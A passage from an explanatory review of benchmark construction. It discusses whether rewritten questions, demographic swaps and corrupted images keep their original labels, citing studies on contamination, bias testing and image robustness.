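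| New questions testing recall and understanding | 0.655 | 0.971 | 0.965 |

No strategy did well on both fidelity and resistance. Light edits had high fidelity but barely improved resistance, which fits Opoku and Banahene's finding that most of the benefit of a leak carried over to paraphrases. MPA improved resistance more, but it changed 31.4% of the clean models' results. Intensive contamination changed 14.8% of results on the original questions and 11.1% on MPA's versions, an improvement of 3.7 points. None of the 16 meaning-preserving strategies had significantly higher resistance than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. The four strategies that generate new questions had significantly higher resistance on both benchmarks where Sun and colleagues tried them, but their fidelity was between 0.655 and 0.766.

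Two examples show what can cause low fidelity. The first is a TruthfulQA question, "At what age can you vote?" MPA added a passage about democratic participation and ended with a question about the minimum age in the United States. The original names no country, so a careful answer is that it depends on where you live. The answer to the new version is 18, which makes the inherited label wrong. The second question, from ARC-Challenge, is about the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. A strategy meant to test analysis turned it into a question about how the products of this reaction compare with those of other neutralisation reactions. That may be a reasonable question, but it no longer tests whether a pupil knows that the reaction produces salt and water.

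### Does low fidelity prove that a variant is bad?

Sun and colleagues say that low fidelity doesn't mean the variants are invalid, but they treat it as a reason for a person to check them. The results for shuffled options support this view. Shuffling doesn't change the wording, and the program updates the correct letter, so the item stays valid unless it has an option such as "both A and B". Yet shuffling changed 18.6% of the results on MMLU, because the models were sensitive to the order of the options. MPA also shuffles options, so much of its low fidelity may have the same cause. In a robustness test, these changes would count as faults in the model, but in the fidelity score they count against the rewriting.

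Randomness lowers fidelity too. Many evaluations let a model choose its words partly by chance, so it may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. If it solves the question with probability p each time, two attempts give different results with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, 2026) ran a clean Llama 2 model twice on the same GSM8K questions, and 19.0% of the results differed, so the unchanged benchmark would have had a fidelity of 0.81. When they instead estimated each question's probability of success from 50 attempts, the average difference between two runs was 0.041.

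This doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' multiple-choice scores, because they always took the option the model gave the highest probability. But near-ties between options can have a similar effect, as they did in Yu and colleagues' French tests.

High fidelity is also weak evidence that a variant is good, because a model that gets nearly every question wrong in both versions has high fidelity by default. On RepliQA, every strategy had a fidelity of at least 0.957, including translation into Chinese, but the clean models could answer very few of the questions in any form. Yi-1.5-34B, for example, gained 92.9 points from intensive contamination, so it can't have scored more than 7.1% before. Fidelity is also high when a model gets nearly every question right in both versions. If a model scores 85% on each of two unrelated tests, pairing their questions at random would give a fidelity of about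 0.75.

The direction in which results change is more informative than the number of changes. Random changes go both ways about equally often. A wrong label or a harder question mostly turns right answers into wrong ones. If 15% of results change from right to wrong and only 5% from wrong to right, the evaluator should read the items in the first group.

### Pipelines that filter their own variants

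Newer pipelines use a language model both to write variants and to reject bad ones. In *DVD* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o rewrote mathematics and general reasoning questions by replacing the people or objects, changing the setting, choosing new numbers or reorganising the story. It also wrote the answers, then filtered the results by first checking that the information was unchanged and then judging the quality of the solution. GPT-4o had also written worked solutions for the source questions that lacked them. If it misinterprets a question, it may therefore repeat the mistake at each stage.

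*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) also uses GPT-4o both to write items and to judge them. For each question, GPT-4o describes the ability being tested and proposes five new versions with answers. The judge removes invalid versions, and the pipeline keeps those on which a sample of other models does worst. This process runs for three rounds, with the versions kept in each round serving as examples for the next. The paper is inconsistent about the labels. Its definition of the finished benchmark pairs each new question with the old answer, but its algorithm pairs it with the answer GPT-4o wrote. These answers can differ when the new version changes the numbers in the question.

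Neither study's main text gives the share of variants that the filter rejected. As a partial comparison, Foster and colleagues' pipeline failed to reword 5.9% of its questions. That figure includes only questions for which every attempt failed, so the share of individual rewrites rejected could be much higher.

Knowing the rejection rate would not be enough to work out how many of the remaining variants are faulty. Suppose a filter rejects 200 out of 1,000 variants. If 200 of the 1,000 were faulty and the filter caught 160 of them, 5% of the remaining 800 are faulty. If 300 were faulty and it caught 150, about 19% of the remaining 800 are faulty. To tell these cases apart, people have to check a sample of the variants that passed.

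Liu and colleagues did this for GSM8K. Three annotators with mathematical expertise examined 100 of the final questions and judged 96 correct and 95 true to the original purpose. Given the sample size, the true share of incorrect items could be about 1% to 10%. One failed question had an added division step and was unsolvable because it no longer gave the time needed to compare two distances. Faulty items can't explain most of the drop in scores. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B's score fell from 90.1% to 58.6%, while even 10% faulty items would lower it by only about 9 points. Much of the rest probably comes from deliberately choosing harder questions, so the new scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

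*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates new problems. To check for contamination, it hides an answer option and asks a model to guess it. The test assumes that only a model that has seen the question could succeed. Some guesses were correct even though the problems were new, so a correct guess does not prove a leak. Those guesses may have succeeded because the options followed a pattern.

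Models can also be trained on new items once they are published. Liang and colleagues trained models only on rewritten questions, and the models' scores on the originals still rose substantially. A published set of variants can therefore contaminate the old benchmark as well as the new one. Templates have an advantage because their makers can use the published versions for practice and draw new numbers for each test.

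## Swapping names and demographic terms

Changing Anna to Maria or Adam in the coin question leaves the answer at 8. Evaluators use the same kind of edit to look for bias. They change a name, a pronoun or a word for a social group and expect the same output. If a model tells a man to see a doctor but tells a woman with identical symptoms to stay at home, the evaluator counts that as a failure.

A demographic swap deliberately changes a fact in the test item, whereas a typo or paraphrase is supposed to keep the facts the same. The label stays correct only if the changed fact doesn't matter to the task, and someone has to decide whether it does.

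### From counterfactual fairness to token swaps

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Let A be a protected attribute such as race, X the other things we observe about the person, and U the background factors that A doesn't influence. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every other possible value a′,

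P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow means setting A to the given value and updating everything that depends on it. Suppose an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. To work out what one of them would have paid as a member of another race, we also have to change the likely colour of the car.

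*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler test for text, called counterfactual token fairness. A program swaps one identity term for another, and the classifier's scores for the original text x and the swapped text x′ must satisfy |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε. The test requires no theory of how group membership affects people's lives, so it does not account for those effects. For example, an insurer's model may be unfair because it uses car colour, which can be related to race. Changing only the applicant's race on the form leaves the car red, so the model passes. A single swap also cannot turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple", because both the group and the place of worship must change.

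One difficulty with the fuller definition is that it may make no sense to vary someone's race or gender while holding everything else about them fixed, as Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) argue in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. Garg and colleagues avoid this problem by claiming only to change words, but a model may still infer more from the new words than the evaluator intended.

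### "That's so gay" and "That's so straight"

Garg and colleagues studied classifiers that detect toxic comments, which are rude enough to make people leave a discussion. One classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. Both should score low. But "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" should get different scores, because people often use the first as an insult. The researchers call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

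They excluded most of these pairs by requiring equal scores only for comments that people had labelled non-toxic. If a comment is toxic only because of the group it names, most swaps will make it harmless and so change the label. A harmless comment usually stays harmless, but changing "black power" to "white power" can make it toxic, and the rule doesn't exclude that pair.

They also tried the rule in training, by penalising a classifier for scoring a comment and its swapped version differently. The table shows the average difference between the two scores.

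| Training | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.140 | 0.241 |
| Penalty on all comments | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Penalty on non-toxic comments only | 0.012 | 0.029 |

The classifier learned to ignore identity terms in both toxic and non-toxic comments. Ideally, the last row would show a small difference for non-toxic comments and a large one for toxic comments. With a stronger penalty on all comments, the classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart.

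These small classifiers are long out of date, but one result is still a useful warning that a model can pass a swap test and give wrong answers. When another method replaced every identity term with the same placeholder, the classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same 61% chance of being toxic, although neither sentence is toxic.

### When a swap changes the task

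Swaps can change the correct answer for several reasons:

| Reason | Original and answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The group is the topic | How many women had served on the US Supreme Court by the start of 1990? One | "men": more than 100 |
| The fact holds for one group only | Why couldn't Black South Africans vote in the 1989 general election? Apartheid law excluded them | "white": no answer, because they could vote |
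| The law depends on age | Can a 17-year-old American vote for president? No | "18-year-old": yes |
| An insult has no counterpart | Is "That's so gay" toxic? Often | "straight": rarely |
| A pronoun no longer fits | "Anna told Ben that she had won." Who won? Anna | "Adam told Ben that she had won": unclear |
| A family relationship changes | Her father has inherited red–green colour blindness. Must she have it too? No | "His mother … Must he …": yes |

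The last swap is consistent and grammatical, but it changes the genetics. A son gets his only X chromosome from his mother, while a daughter gets one from each parent, so she may still have a working copy of the gene.

Here is a medical question whose answer depends on a number as well as on the patient's sex:

> A 40-year-old man has a haemoglobin level of 12.5 g/dL. Does he have anaemia by the World Health Organization's definition?

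The threshold is 13 g/dL for men, so the answer is yes. For a woman who isn't pregnant it is 12, so changing "man" to "woman" and "he" to "she" changes the answer to no. If the level were 11, the answer would be yes for both.

A historical example can depend on the question in the same way:

> In 1969, James was a healthy 20-year-old American man. Could the army draft him?

The answer is yes. If James becomes Mary, a woman, the answer changes to no, because the US draft applied only to men. But if the question asks for the person's age five years later, the answer is 25 for both James and Mary.

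### Names as signals

Evaluators often change a name instead of stating a person's race or gender, because real documents contain names. But a name can also suggest age, class, religion or nationality. It may also be rare in the model's training data, and the tokenizer may split it into several pieces while keeping a common name whole. If the output changes, any of these differences could be the cause.

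*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, tries to separate some of the effects of changing a patient's gender and first name. Its main swap changes both. One control changes only the gender, so "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". Another changes only the name, replacing Keisha with Aaliyah, from the same pool of Black women's names.

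Both controls are useful, but each introduces a mismatch. A man called Keisha is unusual, and a model might react to that. The name-only swap keeps the intended race and gender but conflicts with the woman's age, because Aaliyah became popular in the United States only in the 1990s and is an unlikely name for a 59-year-old.

Swapping names can also make a bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a model takes 10 points off any applicant it classifies as Black, and it classifies 60% of the names on one list and 10% of those on the comparison list that way. The measured difference is (0.6 − 0.1) × 10, or 5 points, which is half the real penalty. Evaluators can check for this beforehand by asking people, and the model itself, what they infer from each name.

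### Bias scores that depend on the template

Many bias tests put names, pronouns and occupations into fixed sentences. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) examined whether the choice of sentences affects the result. In Winogender, one of the benchmarks it used, a model has to work out who a pronoun refers to in sentences about two people, such as an engineer and a client. If the model links "he" to the engineer but "she" to the client, the pair of sentences counts as evidence of bias.

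The study added adjectives or clauses to the sentences, or replaced words with synonyms, in ways that should have had nothing to do with gender. Adding adjectives after the occupations made one model look 10% less biased. SpanBERT looked less biased than a small version of UnifiedQA on the original sentences, but more biased when the sentences had an adjective before the occupation.

The models are old, but the scoring rule would still be flawed with newer ones because it counts mismatches without checking which answer is correct. A model that ignores gender and guesses at random between the two people gives different answers for "he" and "she" half the time, so it looks heavily biased. A model's bias score can also rise if a longer sentence makes it guess more often.

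In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) propose comparing every swap with a harmless rewording. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when the patient's gender changed, and 14.1% of the time when a program paraphrased one sentence. The 14.9% figure would look like strong evidence of gender bias without the paraphrasing result for comparison.

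The paraphrases also have to change about as much of the text as the swap does. In one of their tests, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as paraphrases altered more of the text. They therefore repeated an earlier study of 100 medical cases with two Llama models, using paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as the swap. None of the gender edits had a significantly larger effect than the matched paraphrases.

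A hundred cases may be too few to reveal a modest bias, and a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes a real bias harder to detect. But the method can find bias. When Yang and colleagues asked a Qwen3 model whether biographies described professors or nurses, changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by about 0.6. Very few answers changed, because the model usually favored one answer strongly, so a test that counts only changed answers could easily miss a bias like this.

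### Clinical swaps that experts checked

Clinical benchmarks differ in how they check that a swap preserves the correct answer. *DiversityMedQA* (2024) used GPT-4 to remove questions that depended on gender or ethnicity. Its team included no medical professionals, and the paper warns that some such questions may remain. For *DeVisE* (2025), people checked altered hospital notes and found no errors in the demographic replacements. This shows that the notes contained the intended words, but not that the right treatment stayed the same. In *Emerging Challenges in Personalized Medicine* (2023), two medical experts verified that the answers to 100 cases didn't depend on demographics, and a program then added demographic details.

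Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, went further by asking physicians to judge the altered cases too. They first removed cases containing any of a long list of sex-specific terms, such as "pregnancy" and "prostate", which left only 59 of 100 cancer cases for the gender swaps. The list would still miss the haemoglobin question, which contains none of the listed terms. The list also includes "period", so a literal match would remove a case in which the patient has had a cough "for a period of two weeks".

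Three physicians then judged whether the patient in each case could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. The majority's decisions on the unaltered case served as the labels. When the gender cues changed, the physicians' accuracy against these labels fell by at most 2.4 points on any of the three decisions, which suggests that most labels were still correct. The average drop was 3.4 points for GPT-4o and 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B, both now old models.

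The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority decision had stayed the same. Across gender edits and changes of tone, GPT-4o lost 3.6 points of accuracy and Qwen lost 13.0, so changes in the correct answer can't easily explain the losses. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but that is a weak comparison because the researchers had removed the cases on which the physicians changed their minds. The losses may also reflect a general sensitivity to wording, as in Yang and colleagues' tests.

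Physicians don't always agree on which swaps should matter. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, wrote 84 pairs of questions about dying patients that differed in ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these. Three specialists judged whether the ideal answers to each pair should differ. They said no in 91% of their judgements, and all three said no for 67 pairs (80%).

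Much of this agreement could be due to chance. Three people who each said "no difference" at random 91% of the time would all say it for about 75% of pairs (0.91³). Corrected for chance, the specialists' agreement (Fleiss' κ) was only 0.15. They agreed that exceptions were rare but disagreed about which pairs were exceptions.

The type of answer may explain some of this. In one pair, the question is whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other. A plain "yes" is right for both, but a full answer might recommend a lower starting dose for the older patient. Judgments also differed by profession in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), where experts in health equity were more likely than physicians to say that the ideal answers to a pair should differ.

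### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness research has relied too heavily on expecting groups to be treated identically. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They use "difference awareness" to mean the ability to treat groups differently when there is a good reason to.

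Eight benchmarks each contain 1,000 questions for which demographic groups call for different answers and 1,000 for which they don't. One question describes a clothing shop that bans headwear and asks which item it may forbid a job applicant to wear, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice.

The first score is the share of the "different" questions that a model gets right. The second is the share of correct answers among all the questions where the model distinguished between groups, rightly or wrongly. Suppose a model chooses the right group in 600 of 1,000 "different" questions and wrongly singles out a group in 200 of the other questions. Its first score is 0.6 (600/1,000) and its second is 0.75 (600/800). A model that always treats groups alike gets a first score of zero, even if it does well on swap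 tests.

GPT-4o scored at least 0.97 on the older fairness tests that Wang and colleagues used, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Prompts telling models to avoid bias usually made their difference awareness worse. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation might then say that neither sex was.

Newer work suggests that models often have the ability but don't use it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to decide whether group membership should matter before answering. They compared this two-step method with four other prompting methods on four of the benchmarks. It produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark, even though one of the other methods included example questions from the same dataset.

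These four benchmarks are about values, so their labels are open to dispute. One includes questions about whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into particular occupations, and somebody who opposes affirmative action would disagree with some of its labels. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and let users choose the benchmarks whose values they share. The labels for the legal and factual questions are less open to dispute.

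### A default with exceptions, or a reason for every swap

One approach is to assume that a swap leaves the correct answer unchanged unless it falls under a listed exception. This makes large tests practical, and it requires a justification for unequal treatment, which often has none. The specialists' judgements in Akhras and colleagues' study also suggest that exceptions are a minority, at least in that field.

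But even a minority of swaps with outdated labels can still distort the result. If 9% of swaps change the correct answer, a perfect model will appear biased on 9% of swaps. If a list of exceptions removes two-thirds of these swaps, the model will still appear biased on about 3% of those that remain in the test.

The alternative is to justify each swap separately. Kasirzadeh and Smart want researchers to state which facts they hold fixed and what value judgements they make. This would catch the haemoglobin question, but it is expensive. Gourabathina and colleagues needed 7,356 physician judgements to cover the various versions of 671 cases. Experts may also disagree, so their judgements don't guarantee a label.

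Keeping the original label by default is reasonable for the coin question, where the task makes clear that names don't matter. In medicine, law and history, someone who knows the subject should answer both versions before the original's label is applied to the altered one. When experts are divided, as they were on 17 of Akhras and colleagues' 84 pairs, it is safer to leave the pair out of the bias score than to count either response as a failure.

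## Corrupted and transformed images

A slightly blurred photograph of a dog obviously still shows a dog, so evaluators have let programs corrupt millions of images and kept the original labels. This is safe for mild blur, but enough blur makes the dog unrecognizable. Other edits, such as mirroring, leave the picture clear but change the answers to some questions about it.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, which became a model for later benchmarks. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions include noise, blur, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each kind comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph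 and 3.75 million altered images in all, each with the same label as its original.

For a classifier f, let E_{s,c}(f) be the share of images it gets wrong at severity s of corruption c. The corruption error compares f with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012:

CE_c(f) = Σₛ E_{s,c}(f) / Σₛ E_{s,c}(AlexNet).

The division adjusts for how hard each corruption is, since fog hides objects more often than a change in brightness does. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, averaged 76.7% over the 15 corruptions, so it made about three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

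Dividing by AlexNet's errors doesn't correct for images that nobody could recognise. Suppose a fifth of the images are unrecognisable and every network gets them wrong. On the rest, AlexNet gets 80% wrong and a new network 20%, a ratio of 25%. Over all images, AlexNet gets 84% wrong and the new network 36%, so the corruption error is 43% and the new network's advantage looks much smaller than it is.

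### Why the label must fail somewhere

Some images in such a benchmark are bound to lose their labels if the severity keeps rising. Suppose a program mixes an image x with random noise n:

x_α = (1 − α)x + αn.

At α = 0 the formula gives the original image, and at α = 1 it gives pure noise. If the program uses the same noise for an image of a dog and an image of a boat, the two final images are identical, so the labels "dog" and "boat" can't both be correct. At least one label becomes wrong as α increases, but the formula doesn't show at what value.

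Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their corruptions as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing". *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer how a model represents images, leaves out severity level 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. But the same level can be much harsher for one corruption than for another. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) adjusted six new corruptions using image-similarity scores before testing any model, but they were still often harsher at level 5 than natural corruptions at that level.

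### Measuring what people can still see

The same setting can also affect two images differently. Brightening a dark photograph may make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one may wash it out. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore measure the visible change in each image instead of the program's setting:

Δ_v = 1 − VIF.

VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. Δ_v is 0 for an unchanged image and 1 when nothing is left. It is also 0 for changes that people can't see or that improve the picture. The researchers set a limit for each of eight transformations, using the answers of about 2,000 people who had to recognise cars. For frost, they require that a system's accuracy not fall when Δ_v is at most 0.84. The test excludes images beyond the limit.

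Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, covered the whole range from no visible change to complete destruction. They applied 14 corruptions and showed each image for a fifth of a second to people who then chose one of 16 categories. The 7,718 participants gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images. The researchers fitted a smooth curve s(v) to the share of correct answers at each level of visible change v. The score is the area under the curve:

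R = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv.

A network's score relative to people is 1 minus the fraction of the area under the human curve that lies above the network's curve. If the area under the human curve is 0.8 and 0.2 of that lies above the network's curve, the network scores 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

Human accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. For noise, the turning point was at a Δ_v of about 0.8. No network matched human accuracy over the whole range, although the best three did better than people on Gaussian noise once Δ_v passed 0.85.

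ImageNet-C covers this range unevenly. Its five levels of motion blur cover only 33% of it, and almost all of its Gaussian noise images have a Δ_v above 0.5. These gaps can affect rankings, since one network did better than another on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise but worse over the full range.

Shen and colleagues keep the original label even for images that nobody can recognise, but the human accuracy curve shows the point beyond which errors should not be blamed on the network. The object may still be visible at that point, because someone who misses it in a fifth of a second might find it in five seconds.

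### Letting people answer "unrecognisable"

In *VisAlign*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the old labels of corrupted images with the distribution of people's answers. Part of their test set consists of 200 images of familiar mammals, including humans, that they cropped or corrupted at ten intensities. For each image, 134 crowd workers chose one of ten mammals or an option for anything else, including images they couldn't recognise. If 60% choose "tiger" and 40% choose the last option, an ideal model gives those answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

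The workers agreed well with one another (κ = 0.80). Lee and colleagues put the error in each distribution at no more than 5%, but this is optimistic for the most ambiguous images. When 134 people split evenly, the usual 95% confidence interval extends about 8.5 percentage points either side.

The benchmark's classes include rhinoceros and kangaroo, but the printed instructions to workers list hippo and pig as options instead. If the workers saw that list, they had to abstain on even a clear photograph of a kangaroo. The printed list may be an early draft.

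### RobustSpring's user study

Corruptions can also be applied in tasks that have no class labels. In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) tested systems that estimate depth or motion from video, such as how each point moves between consecutive frames. They used 20 corruptions at one severity each and tuned most of them to a structural similarity (SSIM) of about 0.7, where 1 means identical images. They chose 0.2 for noise because SSIM is more sensitive to noise than to blur.

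To check these settings, 14 people looked at a clean frame and three corrupted versions, with SSIMs of 0.95, 0.7 and 0.2, and chose the most "reasonably" corrupted one. In 140 comparisons covering five of the corruptions, they chose the benchmark's setting, 0.7, 87% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Because the three SSIMs were far apart, the study supports 0.7 over 0.95 or 0.2, but not over a closer value such as 0.6. People judged only whether the severity looked reasonable, so the study doesn't show whether the correct answer stayed the same.

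RobustSpring compares a model's prediction on the corrupted frame with its prediction on the clean one, which avoids having to decide whether the correct answer has changed. But falling snow adds real motion to a scene, so an accurate model should change its prediction. It can therefore score worse than a model that always predicts the same thing.

Oei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and measure its effect for rain and snow. When they excluded the pixels covered by drops or flakes, the score fell by at most 5% for rain and 25% for snow. Most of the instability was therefore in the background, where the true motion hadn't changed. They point out that rain is a nuisance to a self-driving car but part of the scene to a film editor, so the right answer depends on the application.

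### LAION-C and its human comparison

Web images are often blurred or compressed, so training on them already exposes models to much of what ImageNet-C tests. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces six stranger distortions. For example, one rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches, or stickers. Each distortion has five severity levels, and the researchers set the highest so that either people or a standard network could only guess among the 16 categories.

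Nineteen students classified 600 images each, with 2.5 seconds to look at each one. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels and includes the best result among the models the paper lists, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Glitches | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
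| Checkerboard of light and dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |

All of these scores use the original labels. To check whether the images still contained enough information to justify those labels, Li and colleagues trained a network on images distorted in the same ways. At the hardest level of geometric shapes, its accuracy rose from 6.3% to 73.7%. At the hardest level of stickers, it reached only 14.3%, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing, so there is little evidence that those images still support their labels.

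A model's success after training doesn't prove that the object is visible. The hardest geometric shapes cover about 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use the background, as a person might guess "boat" from a patch of water. If so, the old label describes what was in the original photograph rather than what can be seen in the altered one.

### Small changes that alter the class

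A corruption can also turn an image into a clear example of another class. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits with a program that finds a similar image of a different digit and copies over parts of the difference. In 55 of 100 cases, at least 70% of the human judges agreed on a new digit. These 55 edits changed an average of 26 of the image's 784 pixels.

They then tested a model with a mathematical proof of its robustness. The proof guaranteed at least 87% accuracy if no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On 100 variants within that limit, the model's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the label never changes. Keeping the original answer when the correct one has changed is the excessive invariance described earlier.

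Ordinary noise can have the same effect without any search. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) shows noise closing the gaps in a 5 until it looks like an 8, and low contrast reducing a dog to a silhouette that could be a black cat.

They relabel such images by averaging the predictions of several classifiers. This takes little effort and suits their purpose of studying how models learn from unreliable labels. The method would be circular in a robustness test, because a mistake the classifiers share with the tested model would count as the correct answer.

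### Rotations, mirrors, crops and colours

Geometric edits can change the correct answer even when the image stays sharp. Rotating an image by 180 degrees turns a 6 into a 9, though it doesn't change the label of a photo of a dog. Islam and colleagues list rotation among the corruptions they say preserve an image's content, but for digits this is true only of small angles. Image-similarity scores are little help in detecting these label changes. Shen and colleagues note that their score works only for changes to pixels, not for geometric ones.

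When a transformation changes the correct label, a rule can sometimes give the new one. If a program mirrors an image of width W, an object that spanned x₁ to x₂ now spans W − x₂ to W − x₁. In an image 640 pixels wide, a box from 100 to 250 moves to 390 to 540. "Left" and "right" also swap, so the mirrored image is a usable test item as long as the program updates the answer.

When a benchmark pairs images with questions, the question determines which edits preserve the correct answer, as it does for text. For example, a photograph might show a ripe banana to the right of a cup. On the wall behind them is a clock without numerals, its hands at three o'clock.

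| Edit | Which fruit is it? | Is it ripe? | Is the cup on the left? | What time is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | Keeps | Keeps | Flips: it is on the right | Flips: the hands show nine |
| Crop to the banana | Keeps | Keeps | No answer: no cup | No answer: no clock |
| Shift yellow to green | Keeps: the shape is enough | Flips: it looks unripe | Keeps | Keeps |
| Strong blur | Keeps: shape and colour survive | Keeps: still yellow | Keeps: the outlines survive | No answer: the hands vanish |
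| New, generated background | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | No answer: no clock |

Mirroring a picture reverses any writing in it, and a colour shift can turn a red traffic light green. Neither edit changes the correct answer if the task is only to name the main object, so Shen and colleagues could include hue changes among their corruptions.

A person who approves the edited photograph without reading the question can't know whether the correct answer is still the same. In *INFACT*, annotators answered the altered video items without seeing the old labels, and the same check would work for images.

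### Images made by generative models

A generative model can put an object in a new setting, but it may also alter or remove the object. For VisAlign, Lee and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to make pictures of animals in unlikely places, such as on the moon or inside an office. They prompted it to avoid faults such as extra and missing limbs, then checked that each picture looked realistic and contained exactly one object. They do not report a rejection rate, so the check gives little evidence of how often the generator fails.

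They also generated hybrids, such as a zebra's body with an elephant's head. The correct response to these is to abstain, because the animal belongs to none of the classes. A check that tests only whether part of a zebra is still in the picture would wrongly keep the original label.

All five networks in the study matched the correct answers less closely on generated images of animals in odd places than on ordinary photographs. One network's distance from the correct answers rose from 0.11 to 0.36, where 0 is a perfect match. The unusual backgrounds may be the reason, but the generator could also have drawn the animals differently. Generating the same animals in ordinary surroundings would help separate these explanations.

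### Which label to score against

Suppose a photograph of an elephant is so dark that only 40% of people recognise it, while the rest abstain. An evaluator can keep the old label, relabel the image by human vote, or drop the image because too few people recognise it. VisAlign's reliability score, for example, uses the vote to set the right answer, which is the original class if more than half of the people chose it and abstaining otherwise. The score subtracts c points for a wrong answer, and the user sets c according to how much harm a mistake would do.

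| Policy | Model answers "elephant" | Model abstains | Model answers "bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old label | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Relabel by human vote | 0 | +1 | −c |
| Drop the image | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

Lee and colleagues consider an objection to relabelling. If a model confidently recognises an elephant in a dark room where almost nobody else can see it, turning on the light could show that the model was right. They reply that nobody can turn on the light in a still image, but this is a weak reply for a benchmark, because its makers have the clean original. They argue more convincingly that a system that guesses when people can't see may cause harm, so developers should first test whether it abstains when it should, and test for superhuman vision separately.

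Relabelling also takes a lot of human work. With 134 people per image, ImageNet-C would need about 500 million judgements. A threshold needs far fewer, because an evaluator can estimate it from a sample and apply it to every image with the same corruption. But the threshold is an average, so some images below it will be unrecognisable and some above it will be clear. It also removes the images that a model might recognise better than people do.

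The choice should depend on the claim the test is meant to support. To show that a model fails where people succeed, an evaluator should use only images that people recognise. Human votes are better for testing whether a model abstains when it should. The old label is reasonable for testing how much information a model can recover from a damaged image, provided there is evidence, such as Li and colleagues' training experiment, that the information is still there. If the evaluator also publishes human and model accuracy at every level of visible change, as Shen and colleagues do, readers can apply a different threshold without rerunning the test.

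## Automatic checks that the answer has survived

A program can compare a variant with its original by wording, meaning or correct answer. Only comparing the correct answers tests the label directly, but this is the hardest comparison to compute, so most evaluators use one of the other two instead.

### High similarity, opposite meaning

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. Inserting "not" after "may" in the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" takes one word edit and reverses the claim. The paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" takes three, so a filter on edit distance ranks the reversal as closer to the original than the paraphrase is.

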